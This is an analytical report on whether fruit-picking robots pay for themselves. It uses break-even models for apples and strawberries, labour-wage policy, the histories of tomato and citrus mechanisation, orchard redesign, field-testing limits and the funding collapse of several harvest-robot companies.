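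A gain of $248.42 a year is worth $20.70 a month. Charlton and colleagues assume that the robot lasts ten years and that the interest rate is 5%. On those terms, a payment of $1 a month for 120 months is worth $94.28 today:

$248.42 ÷ 12 × 94.28 = $1,952 per acre

If one robot covers 40.5 acres a year, the break-even price is $79,046. advanced.farm's expected price was nearly four times that.

The study derives the 40.5 acres from a season of 90 days at 10 hours a day, or 900 hours. Nine arms each picking an apple every five seconds collect 6,480 an hour, or 5.83 million in the season. Spread over 40.5 acres, that is 144,000 apples an acre, but 60% of the model's yield is only about 101,000. At the 15.57 hours an acre used in the labour calculation, the robot could cover about 58 acres in the season.

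The gap might be an allowance for lost time, since the robot would spend 70% of its 900 hours picking 40.5 acres, but the study doesn't mention such an allowance. At 58 acres, the break-even price would rise to about $123,000, still far less than a $300,000 machine would cost.

On the same terms, payments on advanced.farm's robot would come to about $38,200 a year at a price of $300,000. If it picked 2,500 apples an hour for 900 hours a year, that would be roughly 1.7 cents an apple. Two people on board at the model's operator wage would add 2.1 cents. The total of 3.8 cents is close to Cleveringa's 4 cents for a platform crew, and it excludes fuel, repairs and extra damage.

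### How the break-even price changes

Small changes in performance or wages greatly change the price a grower can pay, because the $248 annual gain is the difference between much larger sums. If wages rise by 25%, for example, the saving in picking labour grows by $287, or $316 with overhead and interest, which more than doubles the annual gain.

| Change from the baseline | Break-even robot price |
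|---|---|
| None: 5 seconds, 60% efficiency, 5 points of added damage | $79,046 |
| One operator for each robot | $7,190 |
| One operator for three robots | $103,002 |
| Wages 25% higher | $179,734 |
| Robot lasts 15 years | $106,020 |
| Robot covers 81 acres a year | $181,479 |
| 80% efficiency | $113,190 |
| 3 seconds per apple | $155,281 |
| 1 point of added damage | $224,317 |
| 3 seconds and 1 point of added damage | $300,552 |
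| Honeycrisp instead of Gala | −$112,349 |

At 60% efficiency, only the fastest and least damaging robot in the study is worth $300,000. A slower robot can also be worth that much if it takes 4 seconds at 70% efficiency or 5 seconds at 80%, with one point of added damage in either case. With five points of added damage, no combination of speed and efficiency reaches $300,000. Even at 3 seconds and 80% efficiency, the break-even price is $214,837.

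In the baseline case, each percentage point of added damage lowers the price a grower can pay by about $36,000. Raising efficiency from 60% to 80% increases that price by slightly less, because people would pick the missed apples anyway. If the robot is slow and rough, higher efficiency increases the grower's losses. For example, at 6 seconds and 7.5 points of added damage, a grower would lose more money with a robot that picks 80% of the apples than with one that picks 50%.

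Meeting Bringolf's targets would not have been enough by itself. At 70% efficiency and five points of added damage, the break-even price is $185,059 for the fastest robot in the study, which has nine arms that each pick an apple every three seconds. (Her 5% is a somewhat easier standard, because people also damage apples and the model includes only the added damage.) At 2.5 points, the break-even price rises to $290,986, close to advanced.farm's price, but only for that robot.

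Honeycrisp sells for more and bruises more easily, so robot damage costs the grower more. The negative price means somebody would have to pay the grower to use the robot. If the robot added 1.7 points of damage instead, a Honeycrisp grower could afford to pay $150,000 for it.

### Is the model too kind to robots?

Charlton and colleagues describe their baseline as the performance of current prototypes, but it is much faster than the best-documented orchard machines were. The model's robot picks 6,480 apples an hour, compared with the 2,500 advanced.farm claimed. Each second added to the time per apple lowers the break-even price by about $38,000, so the price reaches zero at about 7.1 seconds if damage also rises by five points. advanced.farm's arms took 8.6 seconds per apple and the Michigan robot's took 9.4.

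The model also assumes slow human pickers, who take 1.5 hours to fill a bin, or about 1,400 apples an hour. At the commission's rate of 1,800 and the same hourly wage, hand picking would cost about $22 a bin instead of $28, and the $248 gain would become a loss of about $82. Growers paid $20 to $28 a bin in 2021, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, so the model's labour cost is at the top of the range.

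A third assumption in the model is that people pick the fruit the robot leaves behind as quickly as they would pick a full tree. That seems unlikely, since they would have to walk past empty branches and look for apples that leaves had hidden from the robot. If each leftover bin cost 25% more to pick, the entire gain would disappear. Vougioukas, one of the study's co-authors, told UC Davis that people working in a half-picked orchard would be less productive and would need a different form of pay.

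However, a robot that also pruned or thinned trees could spread its cost over more of the year, and growers could rent instead of buying. The model's wage is also too low for recent years because it comes from a 2019 budget. Charlton and colleagues conclude that robotic apple harvesting might be feasible in the near future. Higher wages could justify that optimism, but only if the robot were much faster than the ones growers had seen.

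### Strawberries: the cost of missed fruit

Delbridge's 2021 study of Californian strawberries reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Delbridge assumes a $500,000 machine with 16 arms that lasts ten years, costs $50,000 a year to repair and needs $50 of labour an hour to operate it and pack the fruit. If each arm takes 7 to 19 seconds to pick a berry, the machine fills 25 to 69 trays an hour. Delbridge based these values on interviews with Harvest CROO and Agrobot in early 2019, because no commercial data existed.

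The study assumes that the robot does no extra damage, so the results depend on its speed and how much fruit it misses. In the first scenario, nobody picks the berries the robot misses, so the grower loses their full value. The table compares annual profit per acre when pickers earn $1.90 a tray and each arm takes 10 seconds per berry.

| Share of the hand-picked volume that the robot harvests | Robot only | Robot, then people at 150% of normal pay |
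|---|---|---|
| 70% | −$3,466 | $164 |
| 80% | −$706 | $1,713 |
| 90% | $2,053 | $3,263 |
| Hand picking throughout | $3,992 | $3,992 |

("Robot only" still includes hand crews on ground that the robot can't cover in the peak months.)

Sending people in after the robot to pick the fruit it missed improves the result, even at higher pay, but hand picking is still more profitable. Without a second pick, the robot was more profitable than hand picking at this pay rate only with the best values in the study, 7 seconds and 90% of the fruit picked, where it earned $5,407 an acre. At 70%, which Delbridge considered an optimistic estimate of what the leading machines could do in 2019, even the fastest robot would be competitive only if pickers' pay reached $2.50 a tray.

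In these two studies, damage matters most for apples, and missed fruit matters most for strawberries. This is partly because the apple study assumes that people always pick the fruit the robot misses, while the strawberry study ignores bruising, which is a serious omission for such a soft fruit.

The percentages in the strawberry study compare the robot with human crews, who also miss fruit. Delbridge and Zukoff (2023) found that crews on the Californian farms they sampled left 12 to 39% of the berries in the field. A robot that collected 70% of all ripe berries could therefore match a poor crew. In The Packer's *Harvest CROO touts commercially viable automated strawberry harvesting*, Harvest CROO claims it reached human picking rates in the 2024–25 Florida season. If the company is right, its machine has improved greatly since the study.

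### The target keeps moving

A forecast that robots will pay for themselves by a certain year depends on what wages will be. In Washington, wages depend heavily on the H-2A visa, which lets farms hire foreign workers for seasonal jobs. The federal government certified a record 398,258 H-2A positions in fiscal 2025, according to *Trump's farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year* (Wallace, 2026).

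Employers have to pay these workers at least a federal minimum that varies by state. In October 2025 the Department of Labor changed how it calculates this minimum, using a survey of mostly non-farm employers and subtracting an amount for the housing that farms provide. The department estimated that the change would move $2.46 billion a year from workers to employers. The change lowered Washington's minimum by more than $3 an hour, according to The Spokesman-Review's *'Recipe for abuse'*.

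The Adverse Effect Wage Rate for most orchard work in Washington rose from $16.53 to $16.93 an hour on 3 August 2026 (Courtney, 2026, *USDOL announces new Adverse Effect Wage Rates*). The state's 2026 minimum wage is higher, at $17.13, so growers have to pay that instead.

This rate may not last. On 26 August 2026 a federal judge ruled the new method unlawful but left the rates in place while the department writes a replacement. Wallace reports that the department has until 30 December, after which the higher, Biden-era rates would return. Growers may also owe back pay for work since 2 September, although the U.S. Department of Labor's *OFLC Announces Updates to Implementation of the H-2A Adverse Effect Wage Rate* (2026) says nobody owes it yet. A funding bill in the House of Representatives would cut H-2A pay and open the programme to year-round farm jobs, according to the Economic Policy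 Institute's *Using FY 2027 appropriations to build a deportation-to-guestworker pipeline*.

These changes are large enough to decide whether a robot is worth buying. In the Charlton model, with other values at baseline, a $300,000 robot breaks even when labour costs about $29 an hour. A guest worker in Washington cost nearly that much in 2024. The minimum wage was $19.25, overhead added about 25%, and housing, transport and paperwork added roughly $4.50, for a total of $28.56. With a minimum of $17.13, the total drops to $25.91, and the break-even price for the same robot falls by about $57,000 from its 2024 level, to about $232,000.

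Better platforms can also make hand picking cheaper. According to an earlier study cited by Charlton and colleagues, they need to raise productivity by only 13% to pay for themselves. Charlton and colleagues' own interviews suggest that growers use platforms mostly for pruning and thinning. Pickers paid by the bin dislike working on platforms because the slowest person sets the pace. If growers solved that problem, robots would face stronger competition from hand picking.

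In the model, higher fruit prices lower the robot's break-even price because each apple it damages is worth more. If the fresh price rose by 10% and nothing else changed, the robot's damage would cost another $115 an acre and its break-even price would drop from $79,046 to about $42,000. Lower fruit prices raise the break-even price in the model, although a grower who is losing money on every acre may find it hard to borrow for a robot at all.

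## Changing crops and orchards to suit machines

The price a grower can pay for a robot also depends on the plants, which growers can change. Huffman points out in *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting* (2012) that switching to machines often means new varieties, field layouts and ways of packing. California's processing tomatoes are the best-known case.

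### A tomato bred for a machine

Californians used to pick processing tomatoes by hand into 50-pound boxes, often going over the same field several times. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, set out to breed a tomato that a machine could harvest. He selected for a compact vine, fruit that all set at about the same time, and enough toughness to survive rough handling (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010). By 1949 Hanna was working with Coby Lorenzen, an agricultural engineer at Davis, who was designing a harvester to clear a field in one pass.

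Lorenzen's machine cut the whole plant off at the ground, lifted it and shook the tomatoes loose, so it didn't have to find or choose fruit. Twelve people riding on board threw out green fruit and clods of earth. Huffman reports that this took 2.9 hours of labour per ton, compared with 5.3 by hand, which is a saving of 45%, not the 60% that Huffman gives. According to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), the Californian manufacturer Blackwelder was selling a commercial version by 1961 and recommended Hanna's VF145 tomato for it.

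Few growers bought a tomato harvester at first, because Mexican guest workers were still picking about 85% of the crop. The Bracero programme, which brought in those workers, ended on 31 December 1964. In the table, the machine shares and labour hours come from Brandt and French's *An Analysis of Economic Relationships and Projected Adjustments* (1981), and the tonnages come from USDA's *California Processing Tomatoes, 1920-2006* (2007). The labour hours are averages across hand-picked and machine-harvested fields.

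| Year | Share of acres harvested by machine | Harvest labour, hours per ton | Crop, million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1.3% | 6.25 | 2.46 |
| 1964 | 3.5% | 6.30 | 3.00 |
| 1965 | 20% | 5.40 | 2.47 |
| 1966 | 70% | 4.60 | 3.14 |
| 1967 | 80% | 3.90 | 3.19 |
| 1968 | 92% | 3.00 | 4.90 |
| 1969 | 98% | 2.70 | 3.37 |
| 1970 | 100% | 2.30 | 3.36 |

In the first season without the guest workers, the crop fell by 18% and its price at the cannery door rose by a third. Growers had 25 harvesters in 1961, 250 in 1965 and probably about 760 in 1966. (The Henry Ford gives 512 as the 1966 total, but Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry* gives it as that year's sales, which fits better with the 1,300 machines in use by 1970.)

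In a 1969 talk printed with Sims's *Introduction to the Symposium*, Roy Bainer, the dean of engineering at Davis, said that Californians would almost certainly still be picking tomatoes by hand if labour had stayed plentiful. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared California with Ohio, which had hardly used braceros, and found no similar jump in Ohio. But Ohio's growers may also have lacked a suitable machine. Huffman writes that a company making smaller, tractor-drawn tomato harvesters for the Midwest and East only started selling them in 1986.

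The comparison between crops is more convincing. In 1964, nobody had a machine comparable to the tomato harvester ready for strawberries, asparagus or lettuce. Clemens and colleagues tracked six such crops and found that output in the states that lost the most braceros fell sharply relative to other states and stayed down. Tomato output had only a small, brief drop. Growers bought the harvester quickly because of the labor shortage, but they could do so only because Hanna and Lorenzen had started work some 15 years earlier.

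The machine was too rough for fresh-market tomatoes, which were then about a fifth of production. It suited large farms, and by 1971 the number of tomato farmers had fallen by 82%. Sorting by hand remained slow until the mid-1970s, when engineers added electronic colour sorters. Labour eventually fell to 0.4 hours a ton.

### Which crops machines could harvest by 1979

The 1979 figures from Wilhelm's assessment for NASA show which kinds of crop suited machines.

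| Crop | Share harvested by machine in 1979 | Main help or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Almonds, walnuts | 100% | A shell protects the part people eat |
| Tart cherries | 85% | Nearly all go for processing |
| Dates, figs | 85% | Most are sold dried |
| Grapes | 20% | Machines suit wine grapes but not table grapes |
| Sweet cherries | 15% | Bruises show on fresh fruit |
| Peaches, apricots | 13%, 10% | The flesh is soft |
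| Apples | 5% | Fresh apples must be free of bruises |
| Early and mid-season oranges | 1% | Ripe fruit holds tightly to the tree |
| Valencia oranges | 0% | The tree also carries next year's crop |
| Lemons, limes, grapefruit | 0% | Shaking harms the fruit and the tree |

Uniform ripening and tolerance of bruises explain most of the table, but not oranges grown for juice. Juice oranges can tolerate some bruising, so Wilhelm reasonably expected citrus harvesting machines to arrive first in Florida, which grew mostly for juice. The difficulty was getting the fruit off the tree. Huffman contrasts oranges with California's processing plums, which come off easily when ripe and which growers harvest successfully with a similar trunk shaker.

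For machine harvesting, the fruit must also come off easily, and the tree must not be carrying next year's fruit at the same time. Neither condition applied to tomatoes, because the harvester destroyed the plant and the grower sowed a new one the next spring.

### Florida's orange shakers

Engineers in Florida worked on shakers from the 1950s and soon found that removing the oranges was only half of the problem. UF/IFAS describes a measure of harvesting efficiency that also counts the damage to the following crop:

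harvesting efficiency = share of fruit recovered × share of next year's yield kept

A machine that recovers 90% of the oranges but lowers the next crop by 10% scores 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Valencia trees, which came to cover about half of the state's orange land, carry young fruit during the harvest. Shaking the trees late in the season cut the next crop by up to 40%. At that loss, a machine that recovered 90% of the oranges would score 54%.

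Chemists tried to solve this with sprays that loosen ripe fruit, so that the machine could shake less hard. In one Valencia trial, a spray called Release raised harvesting efficiency from about 66% to 80–85%. But Release had only an experimental permit from the US Environmental Protection Agency and never won full approval. The agency cleared another spray, Acti-Aid, in 1973, but it harmed young Valencia fruit. Both sprays usually failed in cool weather or if it rained within two hours of spraying.

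At their peak in the 1974–75 season, these systems harvested only 220,000 boxes, in a state that produced 284 million boxes of citrus in 1980. Freezes then killed so many trees that demand for pickers fell, and the research stopped in the mid-1980s.

In the 1990s, two systems that shook fruit into a catching frame let each worker harvest about 100 boxes an hour, ten times as much as before, according to Growing Produce's *Mechanical Harvesting in Citrus is Always Advancing*. The systems required large, uniform groves where growers had pruned the lower limbs.

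The area of Florida oranges harvested by machine grew from 5,500 acres in 1998–99 to 35,600 in 2006–07, dipped, and returned to 35,600 in 2008–09, almost 8% of the state's orange land (Moseley, House and Roka, 2012, *Adoption of Mechanical Harvesting for Sweet Orange Trees in Florida*). Two seasons later it was down to 11,347 acres, according to FreshPlaza's *US (FL): Citrus industry turns away from mechanical harvest*, and it fell further the next year.

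The tenfold gain in productivity cut growers' harvesting costs by only 10 to 20%, Roka, Burns and colleagues report in *Improving the Economic Viability of Florida Citrus by Enhancing Mechanical Harvesting* (2009). Growers who used the machines well saved $80 to $150 an acre. But preparing an existing block for the machines cost $70 to $125 an acre, according to UF/IFAS (2006), which could use up the first year's saving. Growers could have avoided much of that cost by planting trees with higher branches. Gaps in the groves also added to costs, because the operator had to drive past each missing tree (UF/IFAS, 2008).

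Growers also feared that the shakers would harm their trees. The machines broke branches and scuffed bark, and the trials that had found no lasting harm ran for four seasons at most, while growers expected a tree to produce for at least 20 years. Moseley and colleagues therefore analysed ten years of records from four commercial operations and found no loss of yield from machine harvesting. However, the growers had chosen which blocks to shake and may have kept the machines away from their weaker trees.

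Citrus greening seemed to justify that caution. Dave Crumbly, who managed harvesting at a large growers' cooperative, said, "Greening magnifies the problem." WUFT (2012) reported that in November 2012 Bob Ebel of the University of Florida still saw "a tremendous future" for the machines. Active research ended around 2013. UF/IFAS attributes this to greening and to difficulties registering a spray to loosen the fruit.

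Greening probably explains the collapse better than it explains the low peak. In April 2009, before the steep fall, Roka and colleagues already described adoption as stuck at 7% of acreage. Without an approved spray, the machines couldn't harvest nearly 40% of the Valencia crop. The Florida orange industry they were built for has since mostly disappeared, with production falling 94% in the 25 years to 2025 (WLRN, 2025).

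### Preparing fresh fruit for robots

Robots that pick one fruit at a time need to see and reach the fruit, but they don't need it all to come off the tree at once. The main change in apple orchards is the planar canopy, in which growers train trees on a trellis into a thin vertical or angled wall. Vougioukas and colleagues report that these canopies expose more of the fruit and can raise yields, although angled ones may be harder for a robot to reach into.

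Growers therefore have a reason to plant flat trees even if harvesting robots never arrive. But flat trees also make human pickers more productive, so robot companies have to compete with a cheaper hand harvest.

Abundant Robotics tested its apple picker on both vertical and angled trellises, and the company's Dan Steere said the results depended more on how growers pruned and thinned the canopy than on its style. The share of apples the robot picked could vary by as much as 20% depending on this preparation, according to Fruit Growers News' *Washington growers explore robotic apple harvesting at industry meetings* (2018).

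Scott Jacky, who grew Pacific Gala apples near Royal City, Washington, thinned a test area for Abundant's robot until the robot could reach 67% of the fruit. The area yielded 82 bins an acre, compared with 105 in a block outside the test. In the apple model of Charlton and colleagues, a bin brings in about $398 and costs about $273 to pick, haul and pack, so losing 23 bins would cost a grower about $2,900 an acre. The robot in that model saves only $248.

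Jacky thought they had been "a little overzealous with the thinning", so a second attempt might have cost less. Thinning can also make the remaining apples larger and more valuable, though Jacky said it had little effect on size that year.

Cherry growers in New York had faced a similar trade-off around 1960. When they pruned tart-cherry trees to suit shakers, harvesting took 60% less time than on unpruned trees and injured the branches about half as badly. But yields fell by about 30% after the pruning, and growers expected recovery to take about three years.

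Few tests have compared the same robot on prepared and unprepared plants. The clearest result is still from the greenhouse pepper robot, which picked 6% of the fruit before people simplified the plants and only 33% afterward. advanced.farm's higher score in a specially pruned apple block is weaker evidence because the variety was also different.

Some changes are quicker than replanting an orchard. Greenhouse growers routinely strip the lower leaves from tomato plants, which exposes the ripe fruit to human pickers and to the robots that now work there. Strawberry growers can plant in raised gutters, so that the berries hang over the edge at about waist height instead of lying among leaves on the ground. Berries on varieties with longer stems hang farther out, which gives a cutter more room. These changes also cost money. Gutters make picking easier for people too, because they no longer have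 to bend down.

Mechanical harvesting can also change the product. Huffman describes an experimental harvester for fresh sweet cherries that knocks the fruit off short, Y-shaped trees after a spray loosens it. The cherries come off without their stems, and Huffman cites research suggesting that shoppers would get used to this. The harvester was expected to cut harvest labour by 80 to 90%, but growers would have had to replant, spray and persuade shops to sell stemless cherries.

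### How long replanting takes

Tomato growers could switch to VF145 in a single spring. A fruit grower who wants a different kind of tree has to remove one that may have many productive years left, and then wait for the new one to bear. If growers replant the same share of land each year, then

years until a given share of the land is ready = share wanted ÷ share replanted each year + years until the first harvest

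Florida's citrus records give two actual planting rates. Around 2006, more than 93% of the state's citrus land had bearing trees and the rest had trees less than three years old, so growers were planting at most 2.3% of the land a year. They planted faster after the freezes, when they had lost much of their crop anyway. Bearing area rose from 508,000 acres in 1985 to 815,000 in 1996, an average yearly gain of about 3.4% of the final area. The last row of the table instead assumes that growers replace every tree at 20 years. All three rows allow three years before the first harvest.

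| Basis | Land planted each year | Years to replant half | Years until that half bears fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida citrus, about 2006 | At most 2.3% | At least 21 | At least 24 |
| Florida citrus after the freezes | 3.4% | 15 | 18 |
| Every tree replaced at 20 years | 5% | 10 | 13 |

These are rough estimates from one crop in one state. Apple growers may replant sooner, since they also replace trees when a variety goes out of fashion. But the table's figures hold only if every new planting suits the machine. If only half do, replanting takes twice as long. Citrus trees also need about ten years to reach full production, so a robot would have less to pick in a new grove's first harvests.

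The wait is even longer if neither growers nor developers want to commit first. A grower has to choose a tree shape before knowing which robot will be on sale when the trees mature, and a developer has to choose an arm and a gripper without knowing that shape. An orchard planted to suit Abundant's robot in 2018 would have been three years old when the company closed. Hanna and Lorenzen avoided this problem because they worked at the same university and could adjust the tomato and the machine to each other. Wilhelm reports a similar collaboration on a smaller scale, in which the manufacturer of an apple shaker said that the key had been one grower who was committed to the machine and willing to work with its makers.

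A forecast that robots would be in most orchards within five or ten years could therefore come true only if most growers had already planted suitable trees. The first sales required far fewer suitable orchards. If one robot covers 40.5 acres, as in the model by Charlton and colleagues, 20 robots need only 810 acres. By 2018, Washington growers had trellised apple orchards where Abundant could test its robot, so a shortage of flat trees can't be the main reason the robot never became a routine purchase.

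## One harvest a year: testing, reliability and funding

Even in an orchard of ideal trees, a robot can pick ripe apples for only about three months a year. Its developers can redesign it during the other nine, but they can't test the changes on a real crop.

### How many tests fit into ten years

advanced.farm worked to this calendar. It began field studies in Washington in 2021 and picked its first apple in the 2022 season, according to Beuhler and Hanrahan (2024), in *2025 WA Tree Fruit Research Commission Grant Awards for Technology*. After the 2023 harvest its engineers spent the winter tuning software, redesigning conveyor belts, padding surfaces and switching to lighter materials in the grippers, Courtney reports. Only in the 2024 harvest could they confirm that the machine had become about three times as fast.

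Smaller changes don't have to wait until next year. The company acted on growers' comments during the 2024 season, and its damage rate fell within weeks. So the number of test cycles depends on the size of the change. For example, a small fix might take a week to make and test, while a large redesign might take three months to build and another month to test on ripe fruit.

| Robot | Weeks of ripe fruit a year | Small fixes tested in ten years | Large redesigns tested in ten years |
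|---|---|---|---|
| Apple robot in one region | 13 | 130 | 10 |
| Apple robot moved between hemispheres | 26 | 260 | 20 |
| Greenhouse robot working all year | 52 | 520 | 30 |

An apple robot used in only one region gets one large redesign a year because the harvest is over by the time a second is ready. The estimate in the greenhouse row is slightly optimistic, since growers have to replace their plants from time to time.

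If each redesign let a robot pick a fifth of the fruit it had been missing, it would need four redesigns to go from picking 30% of the crop to 70%. That would take four years in one region, two years if the team also tested in the other hemisphere, and 16 months in a greenhouse. Using ten robots instead of one would reveal faults sooner but would not shorten these times, because engineers would still have to wait for the next crop to test each redesign.

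*Abundant Robotics shuts down fruit harvesting business* (Crowe, 2021) reports that the company planned to work in both hemispheres, with one 90-day season from August to November and another from February to May. This leaves about three months between harvests, minus shipping time. The trees also change with each move, so a better result may only mean that the new orchard is easier to pick. Tevel, the company with the tethered drones, alternated between Europe and South America in 2024. Its general manager, Ittai Marom, told Courtney that also working in the United States while still changing the machine would be "more of a defocus".

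The short season also raises the robot's hourly cost. A $300,000 robot costs $38,200 a year, or $42 per hour of picking over a 900-hour apple season. Working two seasons a year would halve the hourly cost, before shipping. Working ten hours a day all year would cut it to about $10, though a robot used that much might not last ten years.

Developers face the same problem before they have sold anything, because they have to pay engineers all year. advanced.farm raised $35 million over its six years, an average of nearly $6 million a year, and each year had only one apple harvest.

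### Keeping a robot running through the harvest

The Michigan apple robot's 1,738 scored attempts in 2025 add up to about 3.6 hours of work for one arm, or under two hours with both arms running. That is enough to estimate a success rate, but not enough to show whether the machine will still be running in the third week of harvest, which a grower also needs to know.

Dust settles on camera lenses and can clog a vacuum system's filters. Washington's harvest starts in August, when heat strains motors and computers. Danny Bernstein, founder of the test-farm company Reservoir, told Clarridge that "long days of continuous operation" are one reason picking apples is harder than it sounds. Slopes also make it harder to keep a tall machine level when it is carrying full bins. When advanced.farm looked for orchards for its 2025 trials, it asked for relatively flat ground, vertical trellises and rows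 9 to 11 feet apart. These requirements were sensible for a prototype but would have left hillier orchards untested.

Minor faults matter because a person has to deal with them. At 2,500 apples an hour, a robot that needs help with one apple in 1,000 stops every 24 minutes, so an operator looking after two robots is called every 12 minutes. If calls are so frequent that each robot needs its own operator, the break-even price in Charlton and colleagues' apple model falls by about 90%.

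A major breakdown does more harm during harvest because the season is short. Waiting five days for a spare part takes up 6% of a 90-day season, but 36% of a two-week window for one variety. The grower can't easily bring in a crew then, since farms generally have to apply for H-2A workers at least 45 days before they need them. A cautious grower therefore hires a crew anyway, which removes much of the saving from using a robot.

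The possible loss is also large compared with the gain. In the same model, an acre of Gala brings in about $10,000 more than it costs to pick, haul and pack, while the robot adds $248 an acre to profit before the grower pays for the robot. Losing the fruit on one acre would cancel a year's gain on all 40.5 acres the robot covers.

Proving that a machine is reliable takes a lot of running time. If breakdowns happen at random, with an average of *m* hours between them, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is

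e^(−*t*/*m*)

This falls to 5% when *t* is three times *m*. To be 95% confident that a robot averages at least 300 hours between breakdowns, its developers therefore have to run it for 900 hours, a full season, without a breakdown. Three machines could do this in a third of the time. But a redesign may introduce new faults, so developers have to repeat part of the test each spring.

advanced.farm's robots had picked "hundreds of thousands of apples" in Washington by the end of 2024. At that year's claimed speed, one machine would pick 900,000 in 360 hours. The earlier versions were slower, so the real total was probably higher, but three years of trials may have amounted to only about one full season for one machine.

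Ines Hanrahan, who runs the Washington Tree Fruit Research Commission, told Clarridge that the state's growers won't invest in robots until the machines have been tested locally. Their caution seems justified, because it is hard to predict from a harvest in New Zealand how a machine will cope with another region's heat, slopes, varieties and pruning. But local testing adds at least a year to the schedule of any company that starts elsewhere.

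Using fewer parts is one way to make a robot more reliable. Hanrahan's commission has given $61,000 to a project for a robot with two industrial arms that put apples directly into the bin, according to Beuhler and Hanrahan (2026), in *2026 WA Tree Fruit Research Commission Grant Awards for Technology*. It would have no conveyors, tubes or rotary bin filler to repair. The arms would presumably have to travel farther with each apple, so the robot may be somewhat slower.

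### How the companies ended

Abundant raised $2 million in 2016 and another $10 million in May 2017, then failed to raise another round. On 29 June 2021 it put its patents and other assets up for sale. In a liquidation memo that Crowe quotes, the company blamed a lack of "market traction" (roughly, growth in the number of paying customers) during the pandemic.

The memo gives a picking time of two seconds per apple, says the robot could reach 50 to 90% of the fruit, and values the company's "business development pipeline" at more than $100 million. The memo was meant to attract buyers, though, and a pipeline is potential business rather than signed orders. Even by its own projection, Abundant would not have covered its costs before the second quarter of 2024, three years after it closed.

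advanced.farm had more money but spent some of it on another crop. Its founders started in 2018 with a strawberry harvester and raised $10 million, then $25 million, according to FreshPlaza's *Advanced Farm Technologies complete 25 mln Series B funding round*. The backers included the machinery makers Kubota, CNH and Yamaha. The company later dropped strawberries because apple trellises suited machines better and the apple harvest needed more seasonal workers. Only about half of its six years therefore went into apples.

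In December 2024, after advanced.farm's third apple harvest in Washington, Hanrahan's commission awarded the company $250,000 over two years to develop an automatic stem clipper. According to the project description, the robots had become too fast for one person on board to keep up with, and the company would have to remove that person to expand cost-effectively. The grant was generous for a growers' research fund, but it would have covered only about 16 days of the company's average spending.

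The company ran out of money in March 2025 and cancelled that year's harvest. Kyle Cobb, its chief executive, told Good Fruit Grower that development was "on pause", but he had laid off the whole team. He estimated that the company needed $5 million to $10 million over two more seasons to become commercially viable.

Cobb's 2024 figure of $10 million for 20 commercial machines didn't include another $10 million to expand further. At $300,000 each, the machines alone would have cost $6 million, so the lower end of the later estimate probably didn't cover 20 of them.

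CNH, which owns the New Holland and Case IH tractor brands, then bought the company's assets and patents. It had held a minority stake since October 2023, when CNH (2023) said that robots could harvest high-value crops up to five times more efficiently. FreshPlaza's *Robotic apple picking tech acquired to boost automation efforts* reported that most of the technical staff were to join CNH and cited unnamed sources who said CNH intended to keep commercialising the picker.

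Tortuga AgTech, which moved from strawberries to table grapes, also found a buyer in 2025 after it could not raise more money. The growers' association Western Growers names the buyer as "Rishi" in its review of the year, *2025* (2026), probably a misprint for Oishii, which grows strawberries indoors.

In 2021 Western Growers chose the Australian company Ripe Robotics as one of 13 promising harvest-automation companies, partly for its "market traction", according to The Packer's *Western Growers selects these 13 companies for harvest automation*. In 2022 Ripe was close to orchard trials with the fifth version of its fruit picker when it ran short of money. It later shut down, and the Belgian robot maker Octinion took it over, Precision Farming Dealer reports.

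### Did investors give up too early?

The people closest to advanced.farm thought it failed for lack of money. "The industry needs to know we were close," said Jeff Cleveringa, the grower who had hosted the robot for several years. Keith Veselka, another member of the research commission, blamed the timing, since venture capital had become scarce just as a downturn in the apple business left growers unable to provide the money themselves.

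Venture capital for food and farming companies fell about 81%, from $53 billion in 2021 to about $10 billion in 2025, according to Western Growers. The association estimates in *Our Next Move in Automation* (2025) that many farm-automation start-ups need $50 million to $100 million and at least five to seven years to reach commercial scale. By comparison, advanced.farm had $35 million and three apple harvests, and Abundant had $12 million.

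A robot company's closure is weak evidence that its machine was no good, because companies whose farm robots paid for themselves have struggled too. Western Growers studied a laser weeder that cut the cost of weeding 3,200 acres from $2.1 million to $1.3 million in a year. At that rate, the savings would cover its $1.4 million price in less than two years, not counting support and maintenance. Clarridge reports that the weeder's maker, Carbon Robotics, still cut jobs recently.

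The other explanation is that investors left because the robots were not yet profitable. This fits Abundant better, because money was available for fruit-picking robots when it closed in 2021, even if the pandemic made orchard trials harder. Farm investment was $53 billion that year, and two months before Abundant's liquidation, the indoor farming company AppHarvest agreed to pay $60 million for Root AI, which was developing a robot to pick tomatoes and other greenhouse crops.

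The evidence for advanced.farm is more mixed. Its robot was still harvesting on a trial basis in 2024, it left most of the fruit on the trees, and its expected price was nearly four times the break-even price in the Charlton model. But it had tripled its speed in one winter and greatly reduced damage in one season, so two more harvests might have improved it a lot.

Some investors still funded harvesting robots. In July 2025, four months after advanced.farm closed, the Canadian company 4AG Robotics (2025) announced that it had raised C$40 million for a mushroom picker already in use in three countries. Mushrooms grow indoors all year, so the company can test continuously and its customers' machines don't stand idle for nine months.

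CNH's behaviour is useful evidence because it knew the robot well and could afford to finish it. CNH's *Fourth quarter consolidated revenues increased 6%; full year revenues declined 9%* reports adjusted net income of $246 million for the last quarter of 2025, so even $10 million would have been only about 4% of that quarter's income. CNH evidently didn't provide enough to keep the company open. It may have judged that the machine wasn't worth finishing, but buying a company's assets after it closes is also usually cheaper than rescuing it.

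CNH does not appear to have announced an apple picker since. In November 2025 its New Holland brand previewed two driverless R4 machines for vineyards and orchards. They do jobs such as mowing, tilling and spraying, according to CNH's *Autonomous R4 Robot Series Designed to Answer Specialty Crop Farming Challenges* (2025). The R4 was still the orchard robot CNH featured in March 2026, in *World Engineering Day* (2026).

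This silence is weaker evidence against the picker than it would be in a better year, because a company under financial pressure might shelve a good project. In late 2025, CNH wrote down $123 million of research from an earlier acquisition and $62 million of minority holdings. It also expected demand for farm machinery to fall to "historic trough levels" in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Farm Machinery Maker CNH Sees Rebound Delayed Until 2027* (2026).

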